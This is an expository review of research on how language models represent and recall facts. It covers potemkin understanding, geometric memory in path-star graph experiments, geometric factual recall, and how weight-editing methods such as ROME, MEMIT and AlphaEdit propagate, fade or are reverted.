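A model that has a concept should be able to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept, then to judge whether examples fitted it, produce an example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

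The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with error rates of 23% and 29%. On the judging task, the models were wrong in slightly more than a quarter of cases, compared with half for guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words did not rhyme.

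Mancoridis and colleagues use these results to question tests that developers borrow from human education. An exam can test a person's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If someone can define a haiku, we can safely assume they can recognise one. A correct definition from a model doesn't support the same assumption if models can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend, for cases where a model answers such questions correctly without understanding the concept.

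The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it, which is doubtful for some of the concepts in the test. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one. Some errors may also come from other weaknesses. For example, a model trained on text has only indirect evidence of how words sound, so it could learn what a rhyme scheme is and still choose the wrong words. Both objections are weaker for the judging task, in which the model only has to classify an example as fitting the concept or not.

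The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates can't be applied to current systems. The gap between defining and applying a concept may last longer, because next-token training rewards a model separately for learning each. The definition of a Shakespearean sonnet appears in many documents in almost the same words, so a model can learn it like any other common passage. Recognising an unfamiliar sonnet requires the model to represent the poem's rhymes and metre. Elhelo and colleagues found a similar separation for simple facts, where the components that produced an answer depended partly on the format of the question.

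These features are therefore compatible with the failures, since a model may have a well-placed representation of a concept and still define it from memorised text, or judge an example by a cruder cue. Mancoridis and colleagues tested only behaviour, so their results cannot show which of these happened. To find out, researchers would have to compare the features active when a model defines slant rhyme with those that affect its judgement of whether two words form one.

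## How memorised pairs can form a map of their relations

Compressing word counts can recover the circle of months because the time of year affects many words. Arbitrary facts, such as the order of randomly named bus stops, have no such pattern, so a model has to memorise every pair. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on arbitrary pairs and found that the vectors often formed a map, rather than the lookup table researchers have usually assumed. Entities on the same route lay close together even if training had never paired them. The paper's lay summary compares the two kinds of storage to a table of neighbouring countries and an atlas. The table records that France borders Spain and that Spain borders Portugal, while the atlas also shows that France is near Portugal.

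### Two ways to store the same pairs

The experiments use graphs in which each node is a single token and each link between two nodes is a fact to memorise. The model reads a node $u$ and has to predict one of its neighbours. Let $f(u)[v]$ be the score the model gives to node $v$, and $\Phi(u)$ the vector for $u$.

In associative memory, a weight matrix holds the facts:

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(v)^\top W\,\Phi(u),\qquad W=\sum_{(u,v)\ \text{linked}}\Phi(v)\,\Phi(u)^\top$$

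The vectors are random or at right angles to each other, so they work only as labels. Multiplying $W$ by the vector for $u$ gives the sum of the vectors for $u$'s neighbours. The score is high for those neighbours and near zero for every other node.

In geometric memory, the score depends only on the positions of the vectors:

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

To store a link, training has to move two vectors closer together, which also changes their distances from all the others.

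A small illustration, which is not from the paper, shows how this can produce a relation that nobody stated. Take two separate chains, a1–a2–a3 and b1–b2–b3. The table of links for the first chain has two patterns (eigenvectors) with scaling factors other than zero, and it is exactly their sum:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}=\sqrt2\,pp^\top-\sqrt2\,qq^\top,\qquad p=\begin{pmatrix}0.50\\0.71\\0.50\end{pmatrix},\quad q=\begin{pmatrix}0.50\\-0.71\\0.50\end{pmatrix}
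$$

If a model keeps only the leading pattern $p$ for each chain, its vectors need just two dimensions, one per chain. a1 and a3 are at 0.59 on the first chain's axis, and a2 is at 0.84. The b nodes have the same values on the other axis.

| Pair | Score from a lookup | Score from the leading patterns |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 (linked) | 1 | 0.50 |
| a1 and a3 (same chain, never paired) | 0 | 0.35 |
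| a1 and b3 (different chains) | 0 | 0 |

In the full table, $p$ contributes 0.35 to the score for a1 and a3, and $q$ contributes −0.35, so the two contributions cancel. Without $q$, the model treats a1 and a3 as related, but it separates true neighbours from near neighbours less sharply than a lookup does.

Both formulas are simplifications. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also call storage geometric if the map is in a later layer, or if only a probe can recover the distances. They say they don't know how to separate the two kinds of memory in a deep network, which may use both.

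### Finding a path in one step

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether a model can use such a map by adapting the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed in 2024 to make next-token training fail. The task's graph has a central root with many arms, each a separate chain of nodes ending in a leaf. The model reads the name of a leaf and must write out the path from the root to that leaf.

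Only the first node on the path is difficult, because each later node is the only onward neighbour of the one before. With 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first node is right once in 10,000 attempts. The reliable method is to start at the leaf and follow the arm back to the root, which takes up to 10 steps. A model that stored the pairs in a lookup table would have to do these lookups internally, because it must write the first node before any other.

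This task should be very hard to learn if training corrects only the final answer. A model that gets nine lookups right and one wrong still outputs the wrong node, and its error is as large as if it had got them all wrong, so training doesn't reward partial progress. The number of possible combinations also grows exponentially with the length of the arm. Existing proofs of this difficulty cover related tasks but not this one. To test it directly, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze a transformer's token vectors at their random starting values so they could not form a map. The model had not learned the task after 50,000 passes through the data.

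Models with trainable vectors succeeded. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on all the links in a graph and the paths to 75% of the leaves, then tested it on the other leaves. They did the same with Mamba, which has no attention layers. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on the first node reached 100% in the best cases and was far above chance in the others. This held even when the path examples trained the models to predict only the first node, without help from the intermediate steps. The models also could not have assembled the answers from pieces of training paths, because the arms share no nodes except the root.

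The token vectors suggest how the models did it. A leaf's vector was closer to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms. A model can therefore compare the leaf with each arm's first node and choose the closest, which takes one step however long the arm is.

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's version, which puts a new graph in each prompt, similar models fail even with two arms. By contrast, models answered two-hop questions more easily when the facts were in the prompt. Training can build a map of one fixed graph over thousands of passes, but not of a graph that appears in a single prompt.

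The result is also surprising because Balesni and colleagues' models failed on questions about invented couples. A map that placed each person close to their spouse's birthplace would have been enough to answer those questions, so the models apparently had no such map that they could use. But the path-star models learned under very different conditions, from scratch and with one token per entity and a single relation.

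Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tried graphs in which every node on the way to a leaf branches in two, so the model must choose at each step. Accuracy was above chance but lower, especially when the training and test paths came from separate branches of the root.

### Four explanations that fall short

A lookup table and a map both fit the training pairs, so something else must lead the model to form the map. Path-finding practice may contribute, since it rewards a model for representing distant connections, but it isn't necessary. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on the links alone, the leaf and the first node of each arm still ended up close together, and the effect was stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. They then finetuned a links-only transformer to name the first node, and it reached high accuracy on unseen paths, although the accuracy soon collapsed.

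Limited capacity, which would force a model to compress its table of pairs, does not seem to explain the map. According to a theoretical result by Nichani and colleagues, a layer of width $m$ can store roughly $m^2$ pairs of random vectors. For the transformer with width 384, that is about 147,000 pairs, compared with about 100,000 in the 50,000-node graph if each link counts in both directions. In direct tests on graphs with around 15 nodes, small networks learned every pair by lookup when their vectors were frozen, but formed a map when the vectors were trainable and the set-up was otherwise the same. A map also appeared in a network with 512 dimensions, no weight decay and no dropout (a training setting that discourages reliance on single neurons).

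The experiments suggest that gradient descent finds a lookup table more easily than a map, so it is difficult to argue that a map forms instead of a table because it is easier to find. In a wide network with frozen vectors, a lookup table for the tiny graphs formed in two training steps. With trainable vectors, the map took about 100 steps on a tiny path-star graph, and about 200 in a longer series of tests. These numbers exaggerate the gap, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, while the series used 0.01 and 0.001. At 0.1, the map did not form. The results also come from separate training runs, so they don't show one network replacing its table with a map.

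The remaining explanation is brevity. A map would be the shorter description if the links followed a general rule, but arbitrary links have no such rule. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate the storage as

$$\text{lookup: } |E|\log_2|V|\ \text{bits},\qquad \text{map: } |V|\,m\log_2\Delta\ \text{bits}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of nodes, $|E|$ the number of links, $m$ the number of dimensions and $\Delta$ the number of distinct positions along each one. In a ring of 1,024 nodes, for example, a table needs $1{,}024\times10=10{,}240$ bits, or 20,480 if it stores each link in both directions. A two-dimensional map with 512 positions per axis needs $1{,}024\times2\times9=18{,}432$. The map saves little at best. The calculation covers only sparse graphs such as rings and path-stars, in which there are about as many links as nodes.

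These experiments rule out simple versions of the four explanations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open the possibility that the map is simpler by a subtler measure of complexity, such as how sensitive the error is to small changes in the weights.

In the paper's experiments, the network tended to form a map, but this depended on the training settings. On a ring of 15 nodes, the researchers tested whether the vectors alone, with one adjustable strength per direction, still ranked each node's true neighbours above all other nodes. They did when the initial vectors were small, as is usual in GPT-type models. When the initial vectors were 50 times larger and the learning rate was low, the network learned a pure lookup table instead. Raising the learning rate, the weight decay or the dropout restored the map.

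### Why broad patterns survive training

To find out where the map comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler model based on Node2Vec, a method that gives each node in a graph a vector. Their version has no layer between the input and output vectors, so there is no matrix $W$ that could hold a table. It predicts a neighbour $j$ of node $i$ directly from the vectors:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot v_j)}{\sum_k\exp(v_i\cdot v_k)}$$

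When this model learns the links, its vectors keep the broad patterns of the graph and lose the fine ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Earlier theories of such models attributed it to factors that force compression, such as too few dimensions, as in the word2vec models that Levy and Goldberg analysed. The bias still appeared in the new experiments, which used 100 dimensions, many more than the number of nodes.

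The explanation starts from how a training step changes the matrix $V$, whose rows are the node vectors:

$$\Delta V=\eta\,C\,V,\qquad C=(D^{-1}A-P)+(D^{-1}A-P)^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $D^{-1}A$ contains the proportion of times each node follows another in the training pairs. $C$ therefore measures the difference between the data and the model's predictions. At the start, the vectors are random and nearly at right angles, so each node's vector is most similar to itself and the model mostly predicts the node it has just read. Each pattern in the graph then has a factor $\lambda$ in $C$ that is zero or negative. A training step multiplies that pattern's presence in the vectors by $1+\eta\lambda$.

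The ring of 15 nodes shows the effect. For a wave that rises and falls $k$ times around the ring, the starting factor is

$$\lambda_k=2\cos\frac{2\pi k}{15}-2$$

The broadest wave, with $k=1$, has $\lambda=-0.17$, while the finest, with $k=7$, changes sign at almost every node and has $\lambda=-3.96$. If these factors stayed constant and the learning rate were 0.1, the broadest wave would keep about 71% of its strength after 20 steps and the finest about 0.004%.

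In real training, the factors change as the fine waves fade. The vectors of nearby nodes become more alike, and the model predicts the input node less often. This raises the factors for the broadest waves to zero, and training then stops shrinking those waves. On a ring, the two waves with $k=1$ remain, and together they place the nodes in a circle. The months form a circle for a similar reason, although text also mentions months together when they are several months apart, while training on the ring pairs only direct neighbours.

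This account assumes that the patterns stay fixed during training, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed but did not prove. It also cannot explain why a transformer forms a map instead of an ordinary lookup table, because the simplified model can't form such a table. The transformers' maps were less tidy than the simplified model's, and the researchers suspect that some lookup storage was mixed in.

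Some networks with an extra layer also kept patterns like $q$ in the chain example, which puts a1 and a3 on one side and a2 on the other. These patterns place direct neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. They help the model avoid predicting the node it has just been given. Training on pairs such as "a1 a1" usually removed them. In the chain example, adding these pairs changes the scaling factor of $p$ from 1.41 to 2.41 and of $q$ from −1.41 to −0.41, so the broad pattern, $p$, dominates. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this is why identity statements can help models with two-hop questions. Ma and colleagues used similar statements to counter the reversal curse but explained the benefit differently.

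### Facts with more than one relation

The links in these graphs are all of one kind, while facts about people involve birthplaces, employers and many other relations. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied one-layer transformers that memorised random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations each. They proved that a subject's vector can store the sum of its answers, one for each relation, and that a small MLP can then select the answer for the relation being queried. The required number of dimensions grows with $R\log N$, where $R$ is the number of relations and $N$ the number of subjects. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions. Total storage still grows with the number of subjects, because each one needs its own vector.

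Trained models found a similar solution. With 16 relations, they memorised all the facts with 128 dimensions, compared with 512 when the vectors were frozen. Ravfogel and colleagues also froze a trained model, invented new facts, and calculated new subject vectors that contained them. Without further training, the model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. Its MLP had therefore learned how to select an answer, whereas in the key-value account of recall, the MLP would store the answers themselves.

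This is geometric storage in a narrower sense. A subject's vector encodes its stated attributes, but the facts are random, so they have no larger structure for the layout to reflect. The result resembles that of Hernandez and colleagues, who used linear maps to find separate facts in a common format.

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a limit on combining facts. With 10 relations, there are 1,000 possible three-step questions about each subject, such as who employs the mother of someone's wife. Without a chain of thought, a model needs either vectors large enough to hold the answers to all such questions or a large store of facts in its other weights. The path-star graph avoids this problem because every node on an arm has the same answer, the arm's first node. Success on 10-step paths in this graph is therefore weak evidence that a model could answer 10-step questions involving many relations.

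Ravfogel and colleagues studied real facts by training linear probes on five pretrained language models. For three of the models, they used a benchmark built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, where the probes identified the first token of 53% to 55% of the answers from the subject's vector, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The information was clearest about three quarters of the way through the network, so the layers had added much of it to the subject's initial vector. These probes show that the vectors contain stated facts, but not that the models use them this way or that the vectors encode relations that no text stated.

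### How far the result extends

Attempts to replicate the path-star result have so far been small. *Geometric Memory* (Poveda, 2026) reports a partial reproduction by one person. On a graph of 1,111 nodes, the model found about 60% of the paths, compared with about 100% in the original. A run with 1,000 arms reached 100% on training paths and 0% on test paths, but it stopped after 1,231 passes, and the original models needed about 2,000 before they improved. Poveda did not have the resources to test the 50,000-node graph. Maps formed when the vectors were trainable but not when they were frozen. However, according to *Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026), a status report on the same work, the frozen model learned only 0.50% of the links. Because it had so few links to look up, its failure is weak evidence about whether a model can chain lookups.

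A similar question applies to the original result on large graphs, because the models needed to see each link in both directions, and ordinary text states many facts in only one order. When training included only the forward links, the models failed to find paths in either direction. This failure may be a form of the reversal curse. Models formed maps of the tiny graphs from links in one direction alone, so on large graphs they may need the reverse links to form a map, or only to use it.

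Noroozizadeh and colleagues have not shown that training on text produces such maps. In text, a name often takes several tokens, and sentences express the same relation in many ways. Their models were also small and had no pretraining on ordinary text. The maps of months and US states inside language models are the closest natural examples, but word counts already contain much of that structure.

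If language models do store facts this way, Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect that the map could help a model connect facts from different documents, but could also lead it to invent associations. In the chain example, the score of 0.35 for a1 and a3 is useful for judging whether they belong to the same chain, but misleading about whether they are direct neighbours. Ravfogel and colleagues found systematic errors in models with too few dimensions for their facts. In 78% to 84% of the errors, the model gave an answer that was true of the same subject under a different relation, as if it had named someone's employer when asked for their birthplace. Among models with similar accuracy, these confusions were about half as common when the vectors were frozen.

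The map could also make facts harder to change. In a lookup table, an edit can add one entry and leave the rest unchanged. In a map, if an edit linked a3 to b1 by moving the vector for a3 towards the second chain, it would also bring a3 closer to b2 and b3, which were not part of the edit. Noroozizadeh and colleagues did not test this, but they cite work by Nishi and colleagues in which models that had memorised cyclic graphs were difficult to edit.

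## What happens when a fact is changed by editing weights

Researchers can use knowledge editing to make a model answer that France's capital is Lyon. If the model's knowledge is organised by concepts, its answers about where the ministries are should change too. But the result of this test also depends on what the edit does inside the model.

### One new fact in one layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 together with causal tracing. It treats the second projection of an MLP layer as a matrix $W$ that turns keys into values. Here the key $k$ is the whole pattern of neuron activations that a subject's name produces in the layer, and the value $Wk$ is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, describe the steps that ROME and its successors have in common. To make a model give Lyon as the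 capital of France, they would work as follows:

1. Run the model on "France" after several different opening phrases, record the neuron activations at the last token of the name, and average them. This gives $k$.
2. Use gradient descent to find a change to the vector at that token that makes "Lyon" the likely completion of "The capital of France is". A penalty keeps the completions of "France is a" close to the original ones. This gives the new value $v^*$.
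3. Change $W$ so that $k$ now produces $v^*$.

ROME's formula for the third step is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The matrix $C$ records how the keys vary over a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ puts the change mainly in directions where other keys usually have small components. Because the added matrix has rank one, it can only add a multiple of the vector $v^*-Wk$, and the size of that multiple depends on the key.

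The side effects are easiest to see if the components of the keys are uncorrelated and vary equally, so that $C$ drops out, and if every key has length 1. With $r=v^*-Wk$, another key $k'$ then gives

$$W'k'=Wk'+(k\cdot k')\,r$$

If the key for Belgium has an overlap of 0.6 with the key for France, Belgium's vector receives 0.6 of the change meant for France, and "Lyon" becomes a more likely answer to questions about Belgium. Whether the model gives that answer depends on how strongly it preferred "Brussels" and on what the later layers do. If the key for "the French finance ministry" has no overlap with the key for France, the ministry's vector doesn't change, even if the ministry should move with the capital. This is because the formula accounts for the overlap between keys but not for which facts follow from others.

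### Many facts and protected facts

MEMIT, a 2023 successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads each change over several neighbouring layers. AlphaEdit (2025) builds on MEMIT and tries to protect other knowledge. Park and colleagues give its update as

$$\Delta=RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+KK^\top P+I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the facts to edit, the columns of $R$ are the changes needed in their values, and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The matrix $P$ removes the part of a key that lies along the keys of knowledge to preserve, so the update has no effect on the preserved keys.

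In the example with two countries, let $k=(1,0)$ for France and $k'=(0.6,0.8)$ for Belgium. ROME's update is $r\,(1,0)$. Protecting Belgium completely changes the update to $r\,(1,-0.75)$, if we leave out the regularising terms in AlphaEdit's formula. France still receives $r$, and Belgium receives $(0.6-0.75\times0.8)\,r=0$. But a third country with the key $(0.8,-0.6)$ now receives $1.25\,r$, up from $0.8\,r$. More generally, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* that to leave a key with overlap $d$ untouched, the update has to be at least $1/\sqrt{1-d^2}$ times as large, which is 1.25 for an overlap of 0.6.

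In practice, the keys of different subjects overlap. Park and colleagues collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and separated the directions most keys share from those that distinguish one subject from another. When they tested edited models on other subjects, the shared directions accounted for 68% of MEMIT's unwanted change and 81% of AlphaEdit's, measured by squared size in the first edited layer. Their method, SUIT, removes the shared directions from the key before calculating the update, which reduced the figure to 2%.

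After 1,000 edits to LLaMA 3 8B, made in batches of 100, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer for 97.3% of the edited facts but kept only 31.0% of the right answers about other subjects. With SUIT, the figures were 99.7% and 74.2%. SUIT also restricts how the value may change, so the cleaner key may not explain the whole gain. Still, much of editing's effect on unrelated facts evidently comes from overlapping keys rather than from any link between the facts.

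### Whether related facts follow

Earlier tests of editing checked whether the model still gave the new answer when the question was reworded and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) also tested facts that should change as a consequence of the edit, which they call ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits. Some are real facts that entered Wikidata after July 2022. The others are false, such as London being the capital of France, and concern either randomly chosen subjects or the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with up to six kinds of test, all within two steps of the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

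| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Include Carminowe's profession among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Name Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
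| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Still give the right name for Prince's mother |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually installed the edited fact but did badly on most of the six tests. Larger models did better, and editing facts about frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. A simple alternative, putting the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, scored best.

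Two later studies edited facts about popular subjects. Park and colleagues made 100 separate edits. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, made 120, and the table shows their results for LLaMA 2 7B as percentages.

| Test | AlphaEdit (Park) | MEMIT (Park) | SUIT (Park) | ROME (Cao) | MEMIT (Cao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |
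| Compositionality I | 48.2 | 25.6 | 49.7 | 20 | 18 |
| Compositionality II | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 13.1 | 100 | 73 | 79 |
| Preservation | 100 | 7.4 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| Relation specificity | 59.7 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 53 | 41 |

MEMIT scored 13.1% on aliases in one study and 79% in the other, so small differences between methods mean little here. The Compositionality II results are much more consistent. Almost no edit carried over to questions that describe the edited subject without naming it.

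The order of the layers may explain why an edited fact is harder to use when the question doesn't name its subject. ROME and MEMIT edit early layers at the last token of the subject's name. In LLaMA 2 7B, Cao and colleagues used layer 5 for ROME and layers 4 to 8 for MEMIT. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't name Prince, so the model has to work out internally who the founder is. By the time it has done so, the computation may already be past the edited layers. Compositionality I questions are easier in this respect because they name Prince, so the model can use the edited fact first.

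Huang and colleagues report higher scores for 839 edits to popular subjects. In LLaMA 3 8B, AlphaEdit reached 60.5% on logical generalisation, MEMIT 58.3% and ROME 53.8%. However, every method in this comparison edited a set of related facts along with each target, so the scores don't measure how far a single change spreads. Their own method, which plans the changes to all these facts together and rejects edits that look likely to fail, reached 72.1%.

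Even with this help, models often changed the wrong facts. In a separate analysis of GPT-J, Huang and colleagues divided the facts around each edit into those that should change and those that should stay the same. Averaged over five methods, 62.5% of the facts that should change did so correctly, but the model also lost the right answer for 64.7% of the facts that should stay the same. These losses were more common when the facts' keys were close to the edited key, as the formula for ROME predicts. The facts that should change did so more often when their keys were moderately close to the edited key, but sometimes less often when the keys were very close. These are correlations, because the researchers did not vary the closeness themselves.

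### How far an edit spreads

Overlapping keys are one case of a broader pattern. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the gradients of two facts, which show how each weight would have to change to make the fact's answer more likely. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

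Here $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the edited fact, $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for a related fact, and $\theta$ stands for the weights before the edit. If the measure is high, a change that affects one fact will probably affect the other.

A single MLP matrix shows how this relates to ROME. At one token, the gradient for the matrix is $g\,k^\top$, where $k$ is the key and $g$ is the direction in which the output should move. For two facts, the similarity is therefore a product:

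$$\cos(gk^\top,\,g'k'^\top)=\cos(g,g')\,\cos(k,k')$$

An edit to one fact spreads well to another if the two have similar keys and need similar changes in the output. Neither condition is guaranteed, even when the second fact follows logically from the first.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested the edited models on RippleEdits. Edits carried over better between facts with more similar gradients, with a correlation of up to 0.85. They found no significant correlation on the tests where the answer should stay the same. They note that they have not established a cause.

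In one failure case, an edit made the models name Syria as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship, but they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probability of "Syria" had risen almost in step in the original and negated sentences, which had very similar gradients. This is hard to avoid in a model that reads from left to right. The words "is not" come after the name, so they cannot affect the vector at the name, and ROME makes the same change there for both sentences. Only later processing could distinguish them. Part of the failure may also come from the models rather than the edit, since BERT often ignored negation without any edit.

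After ROME edited DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, the models also answered "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. ROME applies the whole change whenever his name appears, whatever the question is about. It relies on later layers to use the change only for questions about citizenship, but it optimises the new value only on the citizenship sentence.

Qin and colleagues edited a fact in one language in Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, and asked about it in the other. The model usually failed to give the new answer, even though the edit spread to a contradiction in the same language. The gradients for the fact in the two languages had almost no similarity.

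### Where an edit takes effect

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to justify editing the middle MLP layers, where they believed the fact was stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues raised the main objection, that where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where editing works best. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the original fact.

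Two explanations from 2026 are compatible. Hochman and colleagues suggest that recall takes several steps, so an edit can interrupt it at more than one layer. The other explanation is that an edit can leave the stored fact in place and add a signal strong enough to override it later in the network.

Cao and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B before and after changing a fact with ROME, MEMIT, finetuning, or a prompt containing the new fact. They split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each attention and MLP layer and measured how each contribution changed. In every case, most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and later layers. Attention and MLP layers together reduced the support for the old answer. So even when an edit changes an early MLP layer, much of its effect appears in later attention layers.

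The usual account of recall also predicts this. If an edit writes "Lyon" into the vector for France, attention heads in later layers will copy it from there.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. They tested GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). For each combination of model and editing method, they trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Each zero removes the weight at that position.

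The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 edits from ten relations. Training rewarded the mask for making the model prefer the original answer again, removing few weights, and keeping the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model. The researchers then applied the same mask to edits of facts that were not used in training. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases.

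| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited layer | Original answer preferred again | Top answer matches the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

ROME adds a matrix to the original weights, so anyone who knows that matrix can reverse the edit by subtracting it. But the mask contains no information about the particular edit, so it must remove something that most edits have in common. It also removes original weights at the same positions, so the restored answer has to come from the remaining weights in that layer or from layers that the edit never changed. Redundant recall paths would make this possible.

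Holmov and colleagues also tried editing facts with the mask already in place, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most edits evidently depend on the masked weights, but the researchers' conclusion that edits need these weights is too strong, since more than a third still worked.

One proposed explanation is that the edit adds an exaggerated signal, and later attention layers respond to it too strongly. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times larger for edited facts than for original ones. The average probability of the answer was 87% after an edit, compared with 5% for the original fact in the unedited model. The mask removed this spike and most of the extra contribution from attention. In LLaMA 3.2, the attention contributions changed in a similar way, but the average probability of the answer was still only about 0.02% after editing.

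Holmov and colleagues call this overattention, but they measured how much the attention layers' output favoured the answer, not how much attention the heads paid to the subject. Heads that work normally would also contribute more to the answer if the vector they copy from contained a stronger signal. The experiments support the claim that edits overpower the old answer, but give less support to the claim that they do so by disrupting attention.

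The two studies also differ on the MLP layers. Holmov and colleagues found that the later MLP layers behaved similarly for edited and original facts, and they take this to mean these layers still process the original knowledge. Cao and colleagues found that MLP layers helped suppress the old answer.

### Edits that revert or fade

If the old fact is still in the model, some prompts should bring it back. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which edited models returned to the original answer under adversarial prompts. Cao and colleagues tested edits with two sets of prompts that cast doubt on the edited fact. In LLaMA 2 7B, ROME's edits worked almost perfectly on the plain question but scored only 3% and 41% on these sets. MEMIT's edits scored 12% and 54%.

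Milder changes of context weakened the edits less. Park and colleagues preceded the question with sentences about the subject, the old answer, the new answer or closely related entities. The model edited with AlphaEdit still gave the new answer 91.0% of the time on average, and the model edited with MEMIT did so 74.5% of the time.

Further training can also remove an edit, even if the new text is unrelated to it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled well and compared them with 100 unedited facts that it recalled equally well. They then finetuned the edited models on one of four kinds of material: web text, statements of other facts, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or instructions with answers.

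Editing alone reduced accuracy on the unedited facts from 100% to about 80%, and accuracy stayed there after all four kinds of finetuning. The edited facts were generally much less durable. ROME's and MEMIT's edits faded most after three of the four kinds of finetuning. After the fourth, which used other facts, ROME's edits survived better than those of any other method. Wen and Zhang suggest that this material protected them because it had the same format as the edits. MALMEN, which trains a separate network to calculate the weight changes, produced the most durable edits overall. A smaller test with LLaMA 3 8B gave similar results.

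Wen and Zhang then restricted which of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers could change during finetuning. When only layers after the 40th could change, the model retained edited facts as well as unedited ones. When only five layers could change, edited facts degraded most if those five were centred on the edited layer, while the position of the five made little difference to unedited facts. An edit in a single layer is thus easy to damage by changing that layer, while facts from pretraining seem to be supported by more of the network.

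Later edits can also undo or damage earlier ones. When Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to LLaMA 3 8B one at a time, the model edited with MEMIT gave none of the new answers. The one edited with AlphaEdit still gave 96.5% of them but kept only 16.5% of its correct answers about other subjects.

### Separate storage or a limited tool

Low scores on RippleEdits have two possible explanations. The model may store France's capital and the location of its ministries as separate facts, so changing one doesn't change the other. Or the model may connect the two facts, but the edit overrides only one answer and leaves the connected knowledge behind it unchanged.

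The mask experiment supports the second explanation, because the old answer often returned when researchers disabled part of the edited layer. The doubtful prompts and the rapid fading also support it. Edits also differ from ordinary learning because they are concentrated in a few layers. After Feng and colleagues finetuned OLMo, it could often combine a new fact with facts from its earlier training. A change in the weights can therefore affect answers to related questions, at least when the fact is new and the model has no old answer to return to.

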